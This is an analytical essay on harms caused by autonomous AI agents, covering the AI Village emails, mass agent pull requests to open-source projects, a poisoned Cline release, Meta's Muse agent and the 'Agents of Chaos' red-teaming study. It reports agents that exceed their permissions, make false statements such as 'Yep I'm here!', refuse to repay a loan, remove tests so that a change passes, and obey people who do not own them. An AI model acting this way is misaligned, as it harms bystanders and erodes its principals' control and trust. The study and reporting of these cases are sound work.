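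In August, an agent caused a harm that approving first contact can't prevent. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, had borrowed play money from a user of Manifold, a prediction market site, and refused to pay it back. *When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, by a viewer of the experiment called floomf2653, uses the public logs to trace the refusal. The agent had meant to repay the loan. Then someone hacked its account, and a second agent, whose job that week was the other agents' wellbeing, classed the users' requests for repayment as a coordinated pressure campaign. Opus wrote a note in its memory to ignore the pressure. After that, it refused to pay even if another user gave it the full amount. The lender had agreed to deal with an AI, so this wasn't spam, but it still upset several people outside the experiment.

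### Experiments on people who did not agree to take part

Willison found the experiment interesting but objected that it wasted the time of people who had nothing to do with it. He argued that the decision to take up a stranger's time should stay with humans. emailexpert's *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam*, written from within the email industry, similarly calls an email that no human decided to send "almost certainly spam".

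The organisers defend the project by arguing that ordinary tests can't show what agents do with an open-ended goal and internet access. Tekofsky calls the Village's results "existence proofs", meaning they show that a behaviour can happen but not how often. Binksmith added that the team wanted to see how well agents handle tasks that require access to the real world, such as running a shop or organising an event. This defence, which Gizmodo quoted with heavy sarcasm, has some merit, since few people would have predicted that a request for kindness would lead to Law M.

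Binksmith is probably also right about the time lost. If 300 people each lost a minute, the total was five hours. But that total covers only one experiment, and agents make it easy for thousands of people to run their own. AI Weirdness, a blog whose author often gets unsolicited email about AI, describes six messages from one agent arriving within a minute.

The weak point in the defence is that most of what the organisers learned didn't require anyone to receive an email. They could have held each message in a queue and still seen whom the agents chose, how they found the addresses and what they wrote. They would have missed only the recipients' reactions, which were informative because, as Binksmith admitted, people were more negative than the team had predicted. But the organisers could have asked a few programmers whether they wanted to take part. Tekofsky later compared the project to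 doing anthropology in a real village, but in that comparison the agents are the villagers and Pike is an outsider.

Sage already knew that people in experiments are owed some protection. In September 2025, when the agents designed a study with human volunteers, the organisers stepped in to stop them from misleading participants about payment and ethics approval. The people who got emails in December had less protection, even though they hadn't volunteered. Tekofsky concedes that the organisers could have foreseen the spam but argues that it's hard to predict how severe a particular failure will be.

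Language Log's *From Mark V. Shaney to AI Village, and beyond* sympathises with Pike but points out that, more than four decades ago, he designed a program that posted computer-generated text to an online discussion group, where many readers took it for a person. Neither those readers nor Pike had agreed to take part. AI Village's email to Pike at least disclosed that it came from an AI, but Opus tracked down a private individual's address to send it, whereas the old program posted to a public forum that people could skip.

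### What it helped to have a name for

The email to Pike ended with AI Village's name and web address, so anyone annoyed by it could find the people behind it. Because the logs were public, Willison could work out what had happened without waiting for Sage to explain. Sage could then stop all ten agents at once. Sage also had reasons to care what people thought, because it is a charity that asks the public for donations.

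The identification was imperfect, since the emails carried the name "Claude Opus 4.5" and Willison saw people blaming Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the experiment. The experiment's openness also reduced recipients' privacy. A notice in the email to Pike warned that all conversations with the agent were public by default, which would include any complaint sent in reply. The logs also contained Pike's email address, which Willison removed before quoting them.

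A complaint could protect only people who had not yet been emailed. Pike learned that AI Village existed only after he received its email, and Sage couldn't take it back. No account of the episode mentions compensation. It is hard to say what Sage would owe someone for a lost minute and a ruined morning, and the amount would be too small for anyone to pursue. Sage's reply was also voluntary, and another operator whose emails identified it just as clearly could have ignored everyone.

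Other agents now send email under different rules. In September 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier published a message from an agent that introduced itself as "an autonomous Claude instance, not a person operating one". The agent had 24 hours to turn $4.75 into $10 (Schneier, 2026, *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*). Its instructions forbade it to claim to be human or to borrow its operator's identity. Both rules are sensible protections against fraud, but an agent that takes the second one strictly may also decline to name its operator. A recipient who wants it to stop can then complain only to the agent.

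## Mass pull requests to open-source projects

In February 2026, Nolan Lawson received an email from "Kai Gritun", which introduced itself as an autonomous AI agent and offered to work on PouchDB, a JavaScript database he maintains. Its GitHub account, created on 1 February, had opened 103 pull requests in 95 code repositories within two weeks. The profile didn't disclose that Kai Gritun was an agent, and Lawson knew only because of the email.

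By the autumn, some projects were receiving more code from strangers than they could review. Apache DataFusion, a database query engine, had 500 pull requests open by mid-October. Many of the senders probably mean well, and many of the changes are harmless, but someone else has to spend time reviewing each one.

### Kai Gritun

Lawson works for Socket, a developer security company, which published the case in Gooding's *AI Agent Lands PRs in Major OSS Projects*. CSO Online's *Open source maintainers being targeted by AI agent* (2026) reports that the 103 pull requests led to 23 commits in 22 projects. The agent's work therefore passed review in nearly a quarter of the projects it approached, including Nx, a development tool, and a plugin for the code checker ESLint.

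The agent also advertised paid help with setting up and running OpenClaw, and in its email to Lawson it cited "6+ merged PRs on OpenClaw" as a credential. In the email, as CSO Online quotes it, the agent offered to "start small to prove quality" and didn't mention a price. Socket called this "reputation farming", meaning collecting accepted changes to look trustworthy. It feared a repeat of the attack on XZ Utils, a compression tool. Someone using the name Jia Tan had spent years earning trust there before adding a backdoor, which came to light in 2024, but an agent might build a similar record in weeks.

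That fear is reasonable but speculative. Kai Gritun's activity was not malicious, and Socket sells protection against this kind of attack. A few small fixes in each of many projects also earn less trust than years of work on one. The evidence better supports a commercial motive for Kai Gritun's activity, since the agent openly advertised a service.

It's less clear how autonomous the agent was. The description of it as autonomous comes from its own email, and 103 pull requests in two weeks is about seven a day, which a person with a coding tool could manage. MJ Rathbun's 59 hours of activity were much stronger evidence that no one was typing. CSO Online names no operator for Kai Gritun, so outsiders can't tell whether a person chose the projects or read the email to Lawson before it was sent.

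Kai Gritun sent most of the 95 projects a single pull request, so their maintainers saw a newcomer offering one change, which is normal in open source. Only someone who looked up the account's activity on other projects, as Socket did, could see the pattern.

### The queue at Apache DataFusion

Andrew Lamb, who reviews code for DataFusion, reported on 1 December in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* (2026) that the project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer and 500 by mid-October. The number of accounts opening their first pull request there each month more than tripled between June and October. One account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours. Several accounts sent pull requests to more than 20 repositories within 30 days, and some had submitted over 500 pull requests in a period Lamb doesn't specify.

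These numbers don't show how many of the 500 came from AI, because the queue grows whenever pull requests arrive faster than maintainers deal with them, whoever wrote them. Lamb thought most of the new ones were "almost certainly" the result of short prompts to coding agents, with little or no human review. He inferred this mainly from the pace. The inference is convincing for the busiest accounts, since nobody carefully checks 12 changes to a query engine in three hours, even without having to write them first.

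Lamb had always tried to treat contributors as he would want to be treated. If someone had made the effort to learn the software and write a change, he felt the project owed them a proper review. Once there were more pull requests than the reviewers could handle, he could no longer do this, which he found "deeply demotivating". He began to question the future of open-source software.

Lamb believes that most of the people involved mean well, and that a prompt such as "find and fix bugs in open source projects" is not obviously malicious. MJ Rathbun's operator used almost the same words. Someone who writes such a prompt may sincerely think they are donating labour to a good cause, and may never see the queue of pull requests waiting for maintainers to review.

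### Who pays for the review

Suppose a maintainer takes 20 minutes to review a pull request, though real reviews range from a few seconds to several weeks of discussion. At that rate, the 12 requests that one account opened in less than three hours would take four hours to review. A maintainer who started on the first one immediately and took no breaks would still be working an hour after the last one arrived.

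The total depends on the assumed time:

| Pull requests | 5 minutes each | 20 minutes each | 60 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 from one DataFusion account | 1 hour | 4 hours | 12 hours |
| 103 from Kai Gritun | 9 hours | 34 hours | 103 hours |
| 500 open at DataFusion | 42 hours | 167 hours | 500 hours |

DataFusion's queue would take a full working week to clear even at five minutes per pull request. At 20 minutes each, a volunteer with five hours a week would need about eight months, assuming nothing new arrives.

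The sender bears almost none of this burden. They only have to write a prompt and run a model, and one prompt can produce any number of pull requests. The sender loses nothing if a maintainer rejects the change and gets public credit if the maintainer accepts it, because GitHub shows contributors on a project's page and counts contributions on their profiles. It can therefore make sense for them to send 100 pull requests in the hope that five succeed, even though the other 95 use up nearly 32 hours of other people's time.

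Writing a decent change used to take longer than reviewing one, which limited the number of pull requests. The lead maintainer of Pydantic AI, a software library, calls this "natural back-pressure" in an article for Pydantic and says it has "completely inverted". He returned to work in January to more than 150 notifications, with over 40 more arriving each day. Two thirds of the new ones were pull requests, many of which duplicated work already submitted by others.

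Kai Gritun's 103 pull requests produced 23 commits. At 20 minutes per pull request, maintainers spent about an hour and a half on review for every accepted commit. A useful fix could be worth that time, but the maintainers never agreed to spend it. They also may not need the sender at all, because if the sender contributes only a one-line prompt, a maintainer could have written a better one. Andrew Lamb argued in a January 2026 mailing-list message that reviewers would work more efficiently by using the AI tools directly, and that a contributor who doesn't understand the generated code learns nothing from the review.

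### How harmless requests do harm together

Neil, a maintainer who gives only his first name, received three pull requests in June from someone who had done almost nothing on GitHub since 2018. The pull requests corrected spelling and grammar in code comments. Claude had made the fixes and added itself as co-author. In *Please stop flooding our projects with AI slop to furnish your CV*, Neil (2026) calls the changes "harmless and correct", but he closed all three pull requests without comment.

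Neil conceded that this might have been unreasonable. On its own it was a little harsh, since accepting three typo fixes takes a few minutes, but he was thinking about the next hundred fixes. He suspected that people were using AI to fill out their profiles for employers, and he didn't want his project's list of contributors to become "a reward for asking a robot to fix typos".

If 100 operators each let an agent send one pull request a month to the same project, and each request takes 20 minutes to review, the project needs more than 33 hours of review a month. Asking each operator to be reasonable doesn't help much, because one request a month is already reasonable.

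The requests use up computing capacity as well as time. DataFusion automatically tests every proposed change on shared computers, and the tests used to start within a minute or two. On some days this autumn, they took more than seven hours to start. The delay affected everyone who had submitted code, including people who had worked on a change for weeks.

Changes that are reasonable individually can also do damage together. Several contributors sent DataFusion small patches to the code that plans subqueries (queries nested inside other queries), and each patch added a special case. According to Lamb, these patches introduced a string of bugs that produced wrong results. The maintainers stopped accepting them and began work on a proper design. An agent fixing a single reported bug has no particular reason to notice that the whole approach is wrong.

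Mass pull requests also test maintainers' patience. Lamb used to be reluctant to close anyone's pull request, but came to feel that contributors who ignored review comments or pasted in unedited agent output were "effectively stealing my attention". He notes that other maintainers increasingly accept an agent-written change seemingly because another coding agent approved it. In such cases, no person has done the review that the whole system relies on.

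Maintainers also face a flood of security reports, which they can't safely ignore. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) describes inboxes full of AI-written reports that lacked specifics or identified no real fault, and names OpenClaw as a factor.

### How large the problem is

DataFusion is only one project, and people with a bad experience are more likely to write about it. Researchers have tried three ways to measure the problem more widely.

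In *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026) used GitHub records of more than 1.2 million pull requests from 294 popular projects. They fitted a statistical model to the weekly figures for 2023 and 2024 and projected it into 2025. Actual weekly pull requests in 2025 were 6.8% above the projection, or about 520 extra a week across all the projects. The average increase was small, at fewer than two a week per project.

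More strikingly, maintainers accepted code from one-time contributors (people who submitted just one pull request or issue to a project) at a rate 18% lower than projected. These contributors' submissions may have got worse, or maintainers may have become more suspicious of strangers, and the data can't distinguish between the two. In either case, genuine newcomers are now less likely to have their code accepted.

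Only about 25 of the 520 extra pull requests a week in 2025 came from one-time contributors, and nearly all the rest came from repeat contributors. The comparison does not separate the effect of AI from other changes that year. Bug reports and other issues fell by 8%, although the researchers had expected a rise. The data stop in December 2025, when OpenClaw was about a month old.

*An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026), from the University of Namur, covers the following months. The researchers searched 10,000 popular and mature GitHub repositories for pull requests with a label such as "slop" or "ai-spam", or with similar words in the title, because maintainers often rename the ones they reject. One researcher read the 1,959 results and removed 173 false matches, for example where "slop" meant something else. That left 1,786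 flagged pull requests from 1,074 accounts, the earliest from July 2024.

Flagged pull requests were rare until the autumn of 2025. The monthly count rose from 62 in January 2026 to a peak of 342 in May, and stayed close to that level in June (327) and July (335), when the data end. Maintainers merged only 11 of the 1,786 flagged pull requests (0.6%) and closed the others, half of them within about six and a half hours. In 439 cases they gave no reason, and in 117 the only reason they gave was that the pull request looked AI-generated.

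Maintainers usually call a pull request "slop" when they have decided to reject it, so a low merge rate is almost part of the definition. This makes Raskin and colleagues' comparison with the rate of about 85% in an older study of ordinary pull requests less informative than it seems. The flagged requests otherwise looked ordinary. The median one changed two files in a single commit, as in the older study, and two thirds of them linked to an existing issue. That fits with Lamb's complaint that the code often looks correct but solves the wrong problem, which takes a knowledgeable person to spot.

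Senders disclosed the use of AI in only 13.9% of their original descriptions, and in another 1.6% of cases after a maintainer asked. Some of the remaining 84.5% may not have involved AI, because a maintainer can mistake a beginner's clumsy work for a machine's. But only 4.1% of senders protested against the label or the closure, and not all of those denied using AI. Many of those who didn't protest had probably used it, and others may not have been reading the replies.

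Only 76 of the 10,000 repositories had any flagged requests, and two of them, Hugging Face's Transformers (a library for running AI models) and Click (a Python tool for building command-line programs), accounted for about 42% of the total. The count is a lower bound, since many maintainers close bad pull requests without labelling them or describe them in other words. The rise may also be partly due to a change in vocabulary, because "AI slop" became a popular phrase over the same period.

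The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, estimated from a survey that 25% of incoming pull requests are low-quality "AI slop", rising to 31% in large projects (*New LF Research Survey Shows Generative AI Cuts Open Source Coding Time*, October 2026). Among maintainers, 59% reported receiving more contributions since the arrival of generative AI. Carter's *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* reports that in projects with more than 50 contributors, 64% of maintainers said AI-assisted contributions had made reviews take longer. Burnout was their main concern, ahead of code quality.

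The survey had 234 respondents, both contributors and maintainers. The organisers recruited them through the Linux Foundation's own newsletters and social media and through partners, including the sponsor, Red Hat (Rudra, 2026, *Red Hat Funded a Report*). Only 111 respondents answered the question behind the 25% figure, and they gave estimates rather than counts. People who feel overwhelmed by bad pull requests may well be more likely to fill in a survey about them.

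*AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) reports that six in ten contributors in the same survey said they read every line an AI writes for them and test the result thoroughly before sending it. Hardly anyone admitted to skipping these checks, although about one in five never mention that they used AI. These answers are hard to reconcile with what maintainers describe. The most likely explanation is that the people sending 500 pull requests don't answer Linux Foundation surveys.

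The 25% estimate is a guess about all incoming pull requests, while the count of 76 repositories includes only cases that someone labeled, so the two figures don't contradict each other. The true share of bad AI pull requests is probably far higher than the labels indicate, and it varies so much between projects that an average is of little use to any of them.

Neither the survey nor the Namur study measures how many of the senders were unsupervised agents. On GitHub, a pull request from an unsupervised agent looks much the same as one from a person who pasted in a chatbot's answer without reading it. A few of the flagged requests contain hints that an agent acted alone. In one, the sender had removed the project's automatic tests so that the change would pass, which Raskin and colleagues treat as a possible sign of an agent out of control. But nobody has a count, and claims that autonomous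 agents now send most of the bad code go beyond the evidence.

### 575 pull requests from a maintainer

A large number of AI-written pull requests doesn't have to create work for other people. Todd Rinaldo maintains modules for the programming language Perl on CPAN, an archive where programmers share them. On 17 March 2026, he installed a bot called koan on his personal Claude account. It worked through a queue of tasks, including while he slept, and sent him proposed changes. Three weeks later, he had merged 575 of them across 20 repositories and published 58 new releases, as he describes in *575 Pull Requests in Three Weeks*.

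The bot could not merge anything. Rinaldo says he reviewed every pull request himself, rejected some approaches, and asked for explanations when they were missing. "I was the bottleneck by design," he writes. The changes fixed memory leaks, security holes and old user-reported bugs that nobody had had time to fix.

Some of the new releases introduced faults. Volunteers test CPAN modules on many kinds of computer, and reported 103 failures for the 22 March release of IPC-Run, a module for running other programs. Rinaldo had the number down to zero five days later. Another module, YAML-Syck, went from 52 failures to none, then up to 86 with a different fault, and back to none. A change to XML-Parser broke other people's software, and he had to reverse it.

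The 20-minute assumption gives a rough test of Rinaldo's claim to have reviewed everything. At that pace, 575 reviews take almost 192 hours, or 64 hours a week for three weeks, not counting the changes he rejected. If he worked 40 hours a week, he had at most about 12 and a half minutes for each. That could be enough for small fixes in modules he had known for years, but it leaves little time for hard ones. A commenter made the same point in harsher terms, linking to two XML-Parser changes as examples of what gets through at about 190 a week. Rinaldo replied that he remembered both decisions and had thought both changes warranted, but he acknowledged that one had broken other software.

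The reviews may not have been deep, but it is clearer who was answerable for the results. Rinaldo wrote that he was "accountable for every line that shipped", and his name was on the modules before the bot was involved. People whose software broke knew whom to tell, and he fixed the faults. When packagers for Gentoo, a version of Linux, nearly banned his modules because they assumed he was publishing unchecked AI code, they could take their objections to him.

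He also paid $100 a month for the AI and did the reviewing himself, so he had good reason to stop the bot if its output wasn't worth reading. Some mistakes still affected users of his modules, and one user suggested that he publish trial versions first. But he didn't hand his review work to another project's volunteers. When asked whether he would do the same for other libraries, he said he was thinking of offering to help one called LibXML, and that its current maintainer would have to decide.

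### AI contributions are getting better

Much of the anger at AI pull requests comes from how bad the early ones were, and several maintainers report that the quality has since improved. Miguel de Icaza, who maintains SwiftTerm, a library for building terminal windows, estimates that about 80% of the pull requests he receives involve AI. He writes in *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (2026) that over the past year AI fixes have gone from plainly wrong to roughly right. Earlier, he had found a copy of his project in which someone had apparently set an agent to fix every open issue at once, and none of the fixes was worth merging. Now he is grateful to receive detailed pull requests where he used to get only bug reports.

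De Icaza has also adapted, by having two AI models review a change before he reads it line by line. He says they find flaws that would take him hours to trace. This shifts some of the reviewing work back to machines, although he pays for the models.

The curl project, which makes a widely used tool for transferring data, went through a similar change with security reports. In 2025 its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, described the project as overwhelmed by AI slop. By April 2026, Zorz reports, he said that it had "stopped getting AI slop security reports" and was receiving more and more good ones, almost all made with AI help. Better models probably explain some of the improvement, but they can't explain all of it, because curl had also stopped paying rewards for reports in January, which removed a reason to send bad ones.

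Better code would reduce the harm from mistakes but might not shorten the queue. A maintainer can reject obvious nonsense in seconds, while a plausible change needs a real review. Neil's three typo fixes were already perfect, so better code would have made no difference there. Honesty can also count against a contributor. De Icaza offered a tested bug fix to Godot, a game engine with strict rules on AI, and disclosed how he had made it. The project rejected it. If disclosure gets good code turned away, the 13.9% figure is not very surprising.

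De Icaza welcomes AI-written pull requests because he thinks each one represents a problem that a real user ran into. That is a good reason when someone uses SwiftTerm, hits a fault and asks a model to fix it. It applies much less to an agent with the goal of improving open-source software, which looks for faults whether or not they have affected anyone. In the Namur study, maintainers rejected 46 pull requests for fixing faults that never occur in practice or adding features nobody had discussed, and 92 because they couldn't see any value in the change.

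## People who did not know what was running, what it did or who directed it

Todd Rinaldo could answer for his bot's 575 changes to Perl modules because he had installed it, assigned its tasks and reviewed its work. Other people have lacked some of that knowledge. In February 2026, developers who downloaded a coding tool also got OpenClaw without being told. In September, a man in Toronto knew that Meta's agent was answering his messages, but not that it had invited a stranger to his building. In a laboratory study published in February, agents followed instructions from people who didn't own them, so even an owner who knew an agent well might not know who was directing it.

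Whether "I didn't know" is a good excuse depends on what the person could reasonably have found out and whether somebody else was better placed to prevent the harm.

### Not knowing an agent is there: the Cline release

Cline is a coding assistant that runs on a language model. Developers download its command-line version from npm, a public registry of software packages. At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen publishing credential to release a version that Cline hadn't made. According to Cline's *Post-mortem*, it differed from the previous version only in its version number and an added instruction that installed OpenClaw on the user's machine. Cline replaced the release about eight hours later.

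The security company StepSecurity estimated roughly 4,000 downloads in that time, according to the security news site The Hacker News. Fewer people than that may have downloaded the package, since one developer can download it several times and automated systems download packages too. But Microsoft's threat researchers saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, so the software did reach some machines.

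#### Installed, running and acting

A computer can have OpenClaw installed without running an agent. Installation only puts the program's files on the disk, and OpenClaw doesn't run until its central program, the Gateway, has started. To act, it also needs a model, something to trigger it, and tools or accounts to use.

There is good evidence that OpenClaw was installed, but whether it ever ran is disputed. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, another security company, told The Hacker News that the installation neither set up nor started the Gateway. StepSecurity apparently disagreed. A reader commenting under LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) quotes the company as writing that OpenClaw installs itself as a background service and keeps running even after the user removes Cline.

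Plate is probably right. OpenClaw normally begins with a set-up conversation, which *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes as walking the user through naming the agent and choosing its personality. Nobody had that conversation on these machines. Even if the Gateway started somewhere, it would have had no model to run. The same LWN reader points out that OpenClaw does nothing until someone gives it API keys, the codes that let software use a company's model. No account of the incident mentions the attacker supplying any, and doing so could have revealed their identity.

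There is no evidence that any of these copies became a working agent, and none of the accounts describes one sending a message, publishing a post or changing code. Cline also states that nobody accessed any user data. That's plausible, but Cline audited its own releases, not its users' computers, so its claim is based on what the package contained.

In this incident, therefore, no agent acted in the name of someone who didn't know it existed, but only a few more steps were needed for that to happen. A later intruder would have found OpenClaw already installed, and Shapira and colleagues note that on a personal machine it can by default reach all local files, credentials and services. An agent set up this way could open a pull request from the developer's own account, and the maintainer would reasonably blame the developer.

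Nobody has publicly identified the attacker or their motive. Some LWN readers suspected a joke, and one could think of no purpose except inflating OpenClaw's installation figures. If that guess is correct, it is one more reason to be careful with statistics about how many people use OpenClaw.

#### What the users could have known

The users could have known very little on the day, because they downloaded a familiar tool, under its usual name, from its usual source, and it worked as before. Plate advised people who use packages to check for attestations (signed records that link a release to its source code) and to be suspicious if these suddenly disappear. This is sensible advice for a company with a security team, but it is a lot to ask of somebody who just wants help with their code.

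Their position changed a little on 19 February, when OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) appeared in a public database of software faults. The notice rated the severity as low and advised users to look for OpenClaw and remove it. Updating Cline does not remove OpenClaw, so anyone who updated without reading the notice probably still had it. A developer who read the notice and did nothing has a weaker excuse from then on. But many people never read such notices, so they knew no more after it appeared.

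Cline was far better placed, because the security researcher Adnan Khan had privately reported a weakness in its release system on 1 January. Cline didn't deal with the report until Khan published the problem on 9 February. It then reacted within half an hour, but while replacing its publishing credentials it deleted the wrong one and left the exposed one active. A management page showed no active credentials, so the team believed the job was done. The attacker used the exposed credential eight days later.

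The person who used the stolen credential is the most to blame, but nobody knows who that is. Cline answered for its own part. It admitted both failures, credited Khan, and stopped using long-lived credentials to publish on npm. It now tests whether old credentials have stopped working instead of trusting the management page. Users who are angry about the lapse can complain to Cline, whereas Scott Shambaugh did not know whom to complain to about MJ Rathbun.

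### Not knowing what it did: Muse and the keyboard

Matt Robb, a technology reviewer in Toronto, knew an agent was running because he had chosen to try it. Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes the company's promise that Muse can open a browser for users, fill out forms and "negotiate on their behalf". Later that month, Robb let it handle his Facebook Marketplace listings for a day. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) quotes him as saying he went into it "like a guinea pig".

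One listing was a used keyboard, and the fullest account of its sale is on Chatbots Behaving Badly, a commentary blog by Markus Brinsa. Robb asked 15 Canadian dollars, and a buyer named Usman offered 10. Muse accepted and sent Usman the address of Robb's building. Usman arrived with his wife and daughter, wrote that he was there, and sent a photo of the door.

Usman reached the building at about 9:15 p.m. At 9:27, Robb's account replied "Yep I'm here!", but Robb was out and did not know that anyone was coming. Usman left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. The times come from a message that Muse sent Robb late that night. Robb shared it as a screenshot, and Constantin (2026) reports it in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*.

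By the time Robb heard about any of this, Muse had also apologised to Usman from Robb's account and offered to arrange another day. Whoever designed the feature probably meant well, but Robb hadn't seen this message either.

#### What he allowed and what he disputes

Robb had entered his address as the pickup location, along with times and payment options, and told Muse how to write. When Muse asked for permission to run the listing, he chose "Allow Always" rather than "Allow One Time". These details and his expectations in the table come from Chatbots Behaving Badly.

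| What Muse did | What Robb had allowed | What he disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Answered buyers from his account | Automatic replies to Marketplace messages | Nothing |
| Accepted 10 dollars instead of 15 | Handling conversations with buyers | He expected Muse to ask before it accepted an offer |
| Sent Usman the address | Using the address as the pickup location | He didn't expect it to go to people who made offers |
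| Told Usman he was there | Replies that were "short, casual, and human" | He was out and didn't know about the visit |

Robb's complaint about the address is the least clear-cut. A buyer has to learn the pickup location eventually, so he must have expected somebody to pass it on. He objects to the timing, because he wanted to agree to a sale before a stranger learned where he lived.

When he asked Muse about this, it replied that it had treated the pickup location and his approval of automatic replies as permission to send the address, and added, "I never asked you for consent to do so." This apparent admission is weak evidence of what went wrong inside the system, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation of its behaviour whether or not the explanation is true.

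Robb has a stronger case about the price. Meta advertises Muse as able to negotiate, so he could have expected some haggling. But a friend selling your keyboard for you would normally ask how low they could go before cutting the price by a third.

Even if Robb had approved everything else, the last message would still have been a false statement to Usman, who was standing outside in the evening with his family. Robb wasn't there, and a request for casual, human replies doesn't give permission to make things up. Usman had already been waiting 12 minutes when he read the message, and he stayed for another 11.

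#### Meta's response

David Singleton, who works on Muse, wrote on X that he had contacted Robb to investigate. He added that when Meta had looked into similar reports, it had "consistently learned that Muse was following direct instructions and correctly asked for permission". Robb replied that Muse hadn't asked him about the sale until the buyer had turned up.

Sood (2026) points out in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that Singleton's statement was about other people's cases, so it didn't establish what happened in Robb's. Sood also points out that Robb's screenshots didn't prove that Muse had gone beyond its permissions.

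Both sides were probably partly right, judging by what Robb later said about "Allow Always". Muse had shown him one permission prompt, for messages in general, and he gave it a standing permission. He was not asked about this buyer, this price or this visit, and did not specifically approve them. He and Meta seem to disagree mostly about how much the standing permission covered. Robb has accepted that the permission settings were part of the problem and said that the prompt was easy to overlook.

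Singleton's remark also implies that other users had made similar complaints, although Muse had been available for less than three weeks. If users keep pressing "Allow Always" and are then surprised by what it allows, Meta has written a bad prompt.

Some evidence suggests that a better choice of button wouldn't have been enough. Chatbots Behaving Badly reports that Robb afterwards told Muse to stop sharing his address, tested it with friends' help, and found that it shared the address again. This rests on Robb's word, as told by a blog that collects chatbot failures. If this account is accurate, Muse broke a plain instruction not to repeat what it had just apologised for.

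#### The buyer

Usman knew even less than Robb. The messages were written in the first person and came from a real man's account, with no sign that he might never have read them. As far as Usman could tell, a seller had agreed a price, invited him over, claimed to be there and then ignored him. His negative rating was reasonable given what he knew, and it went to Robb because Marketplace ratings apply to the account holder.

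Robb bears a little of the blame for this. He had asked for replies that sounded human, which made it harder for a buyer to guess that software was writing them. He doesn't seem to have meant to fool anyone, and plenty of people would ask for the same thing to avoid robotic messages. But he knew about the agent and Usman didn't, so only Robb could have mentioned it in the listing.

This is a version of the first kind of ignorance, but the software Usman didn't know about was on somebody else's account, not on his own machine as it was for the Cline users. He could also do less about it, because a Marketplace buyer can't inspect the seller's account the way a Cline user can look through the programs on a computer.

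#### Who could have prevented it

Robb could reasonably have known that something might go wrong. He reviews technology for a living, he had chosen to be a test subject, and he could have opened his Marketplace inbox at any point that day. He could also have picked "Allow One Time", but approving each reply to "Is this still available?" would have been more work than answering the question himself.

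Veronica Rivera, a privacy researcher at Georgia Tech, tells Sataua that using an agent is like giving somebody your keys and a to-do list, and that the risk depends on which keys you hand over. The comparison is useful, but it focuses almost entirely on the user's choice of keys. Robb had to hand over the address for anyone to collect the keyboard, but he had no way to control when Muse used it.

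Meta could have given him one by letting Muse answer routine questions freely and requiring a fresh approval for accepting a price, arranging a visit or giving out a home address. The whole sale would have needed perhaps two taps. Meta also owns Marketplace, so it could have labelled the messages as coming from an agent, which would have helped Usman too. Robb couldn't have built the approvals or the label himself.

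Techlicious describes a second system, Sentinel, that reviews every internet request Muse makes, and reports Meta's assurance that users get a notification before anything sensitive happens. Few things in a Marketplace conversation are more sensitive than giving a stranger a home address and an invitation. Either the system didn't class these as sensitive, or it treated "Allow Always" as enough approval.

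Meta had some warning, too. *Meta’s new AI agent can spend your money on your behalf* (2026), a news agency story carried by TechCentral, reports that Meta released Muse over internal objections, after staff had described it getting around guardrails and exposing users' photos. Those faults were different from Robb's, but they were reasons to be cautious about letting Muse talk to strangers, whatever the law may require of the companies that sell such agents and the people who use them.

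The harm was fairly small. Robb lives in a building with security, he and Usman made amends, and Meta talked with him about what had gone wrong. It could easily have been worse for someone living alone in a house without security. Robb also can't make his address private again by changing a setting.

### Not knowing who directs it: the "Agents of Chaos" study

Robb at least knew that any instructions Muse received had come from him, but an agent that talks to many people may also take instructions from them. Shapira and colleagues studied this at Northeastern University, in the lab whose agent, Mira, had emailed everyone.

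Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with the lab's OpenClaw agents and trying to break them. Four of the agents, Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn, ran on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Doug and Mira ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to a private server on the chat service Discord. The team gave the agents free use of the command line, put no restrictions on their tools, and let them rewrite their own instructions.

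The study separates three roles. The owner operates the agent, the provider is the company that supplies the model, and a non-owner is anyone else who talks to the agent. Non-owners have no authority over the agent, but to the agent, owners and non-owners are both just sources of text. The researchers warn that the identity an account displays does not prove authority.

#### What non-owners got agents to do

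The paper describes eleven cases in which something went wrong. In some, agents followed instructions from people other than their owners and gave those people access they weren't supposed to have. Agents also disclosed sensitive information and were vulnerable to people posing as their owner.

One agent had no tool set up for deleting emails, so it responded to a conflict over confidential information by disabling its email client altogether. It never properly checked whether the information was gone. An owner in that position would have lost the use of the agent's email, and the information might still have been exposed.

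Other attempts failed. One agent refused to help fake the sender of an email, and another recognized an attempt to manipulate it. In a third case, agents shared information about suspicious requests. So these agents didn't obey everyone who gave them instructions, but an owner couldn't have been sure beforehand which requests they would carry out.

The results can't be used to estimate how often this happens in ordinary use, because the researchers were looking for failures and a single successful attempt was enough to demonstrate a weakness. The agents also had unusually broad permissions, and the models date from early 2026, so newer ones may well do better. However, the lab was safer than many homes in one respect, because its agents ran on separate virtual machines and each person could decide which outside services to connect.

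#### Agents that waited for instructions

These agents got into trouble even though they mostly did not act independently. People started most of their actions. Scheduled tasks often failed to run, and even Ash, an agent told to act autonomously, tended to ask for detailed instructions. Setting up email also took more human help than the lab's website suggests.

MJ Rathbun's operator let the agent pursue a goal with too little direction. In the Northeastern study, the agents readily accepted direction, sometimes from the wrong person. Requiring agents to ask before acting would help with the first problem, but much less with the second unless they could also tell whom to ask.

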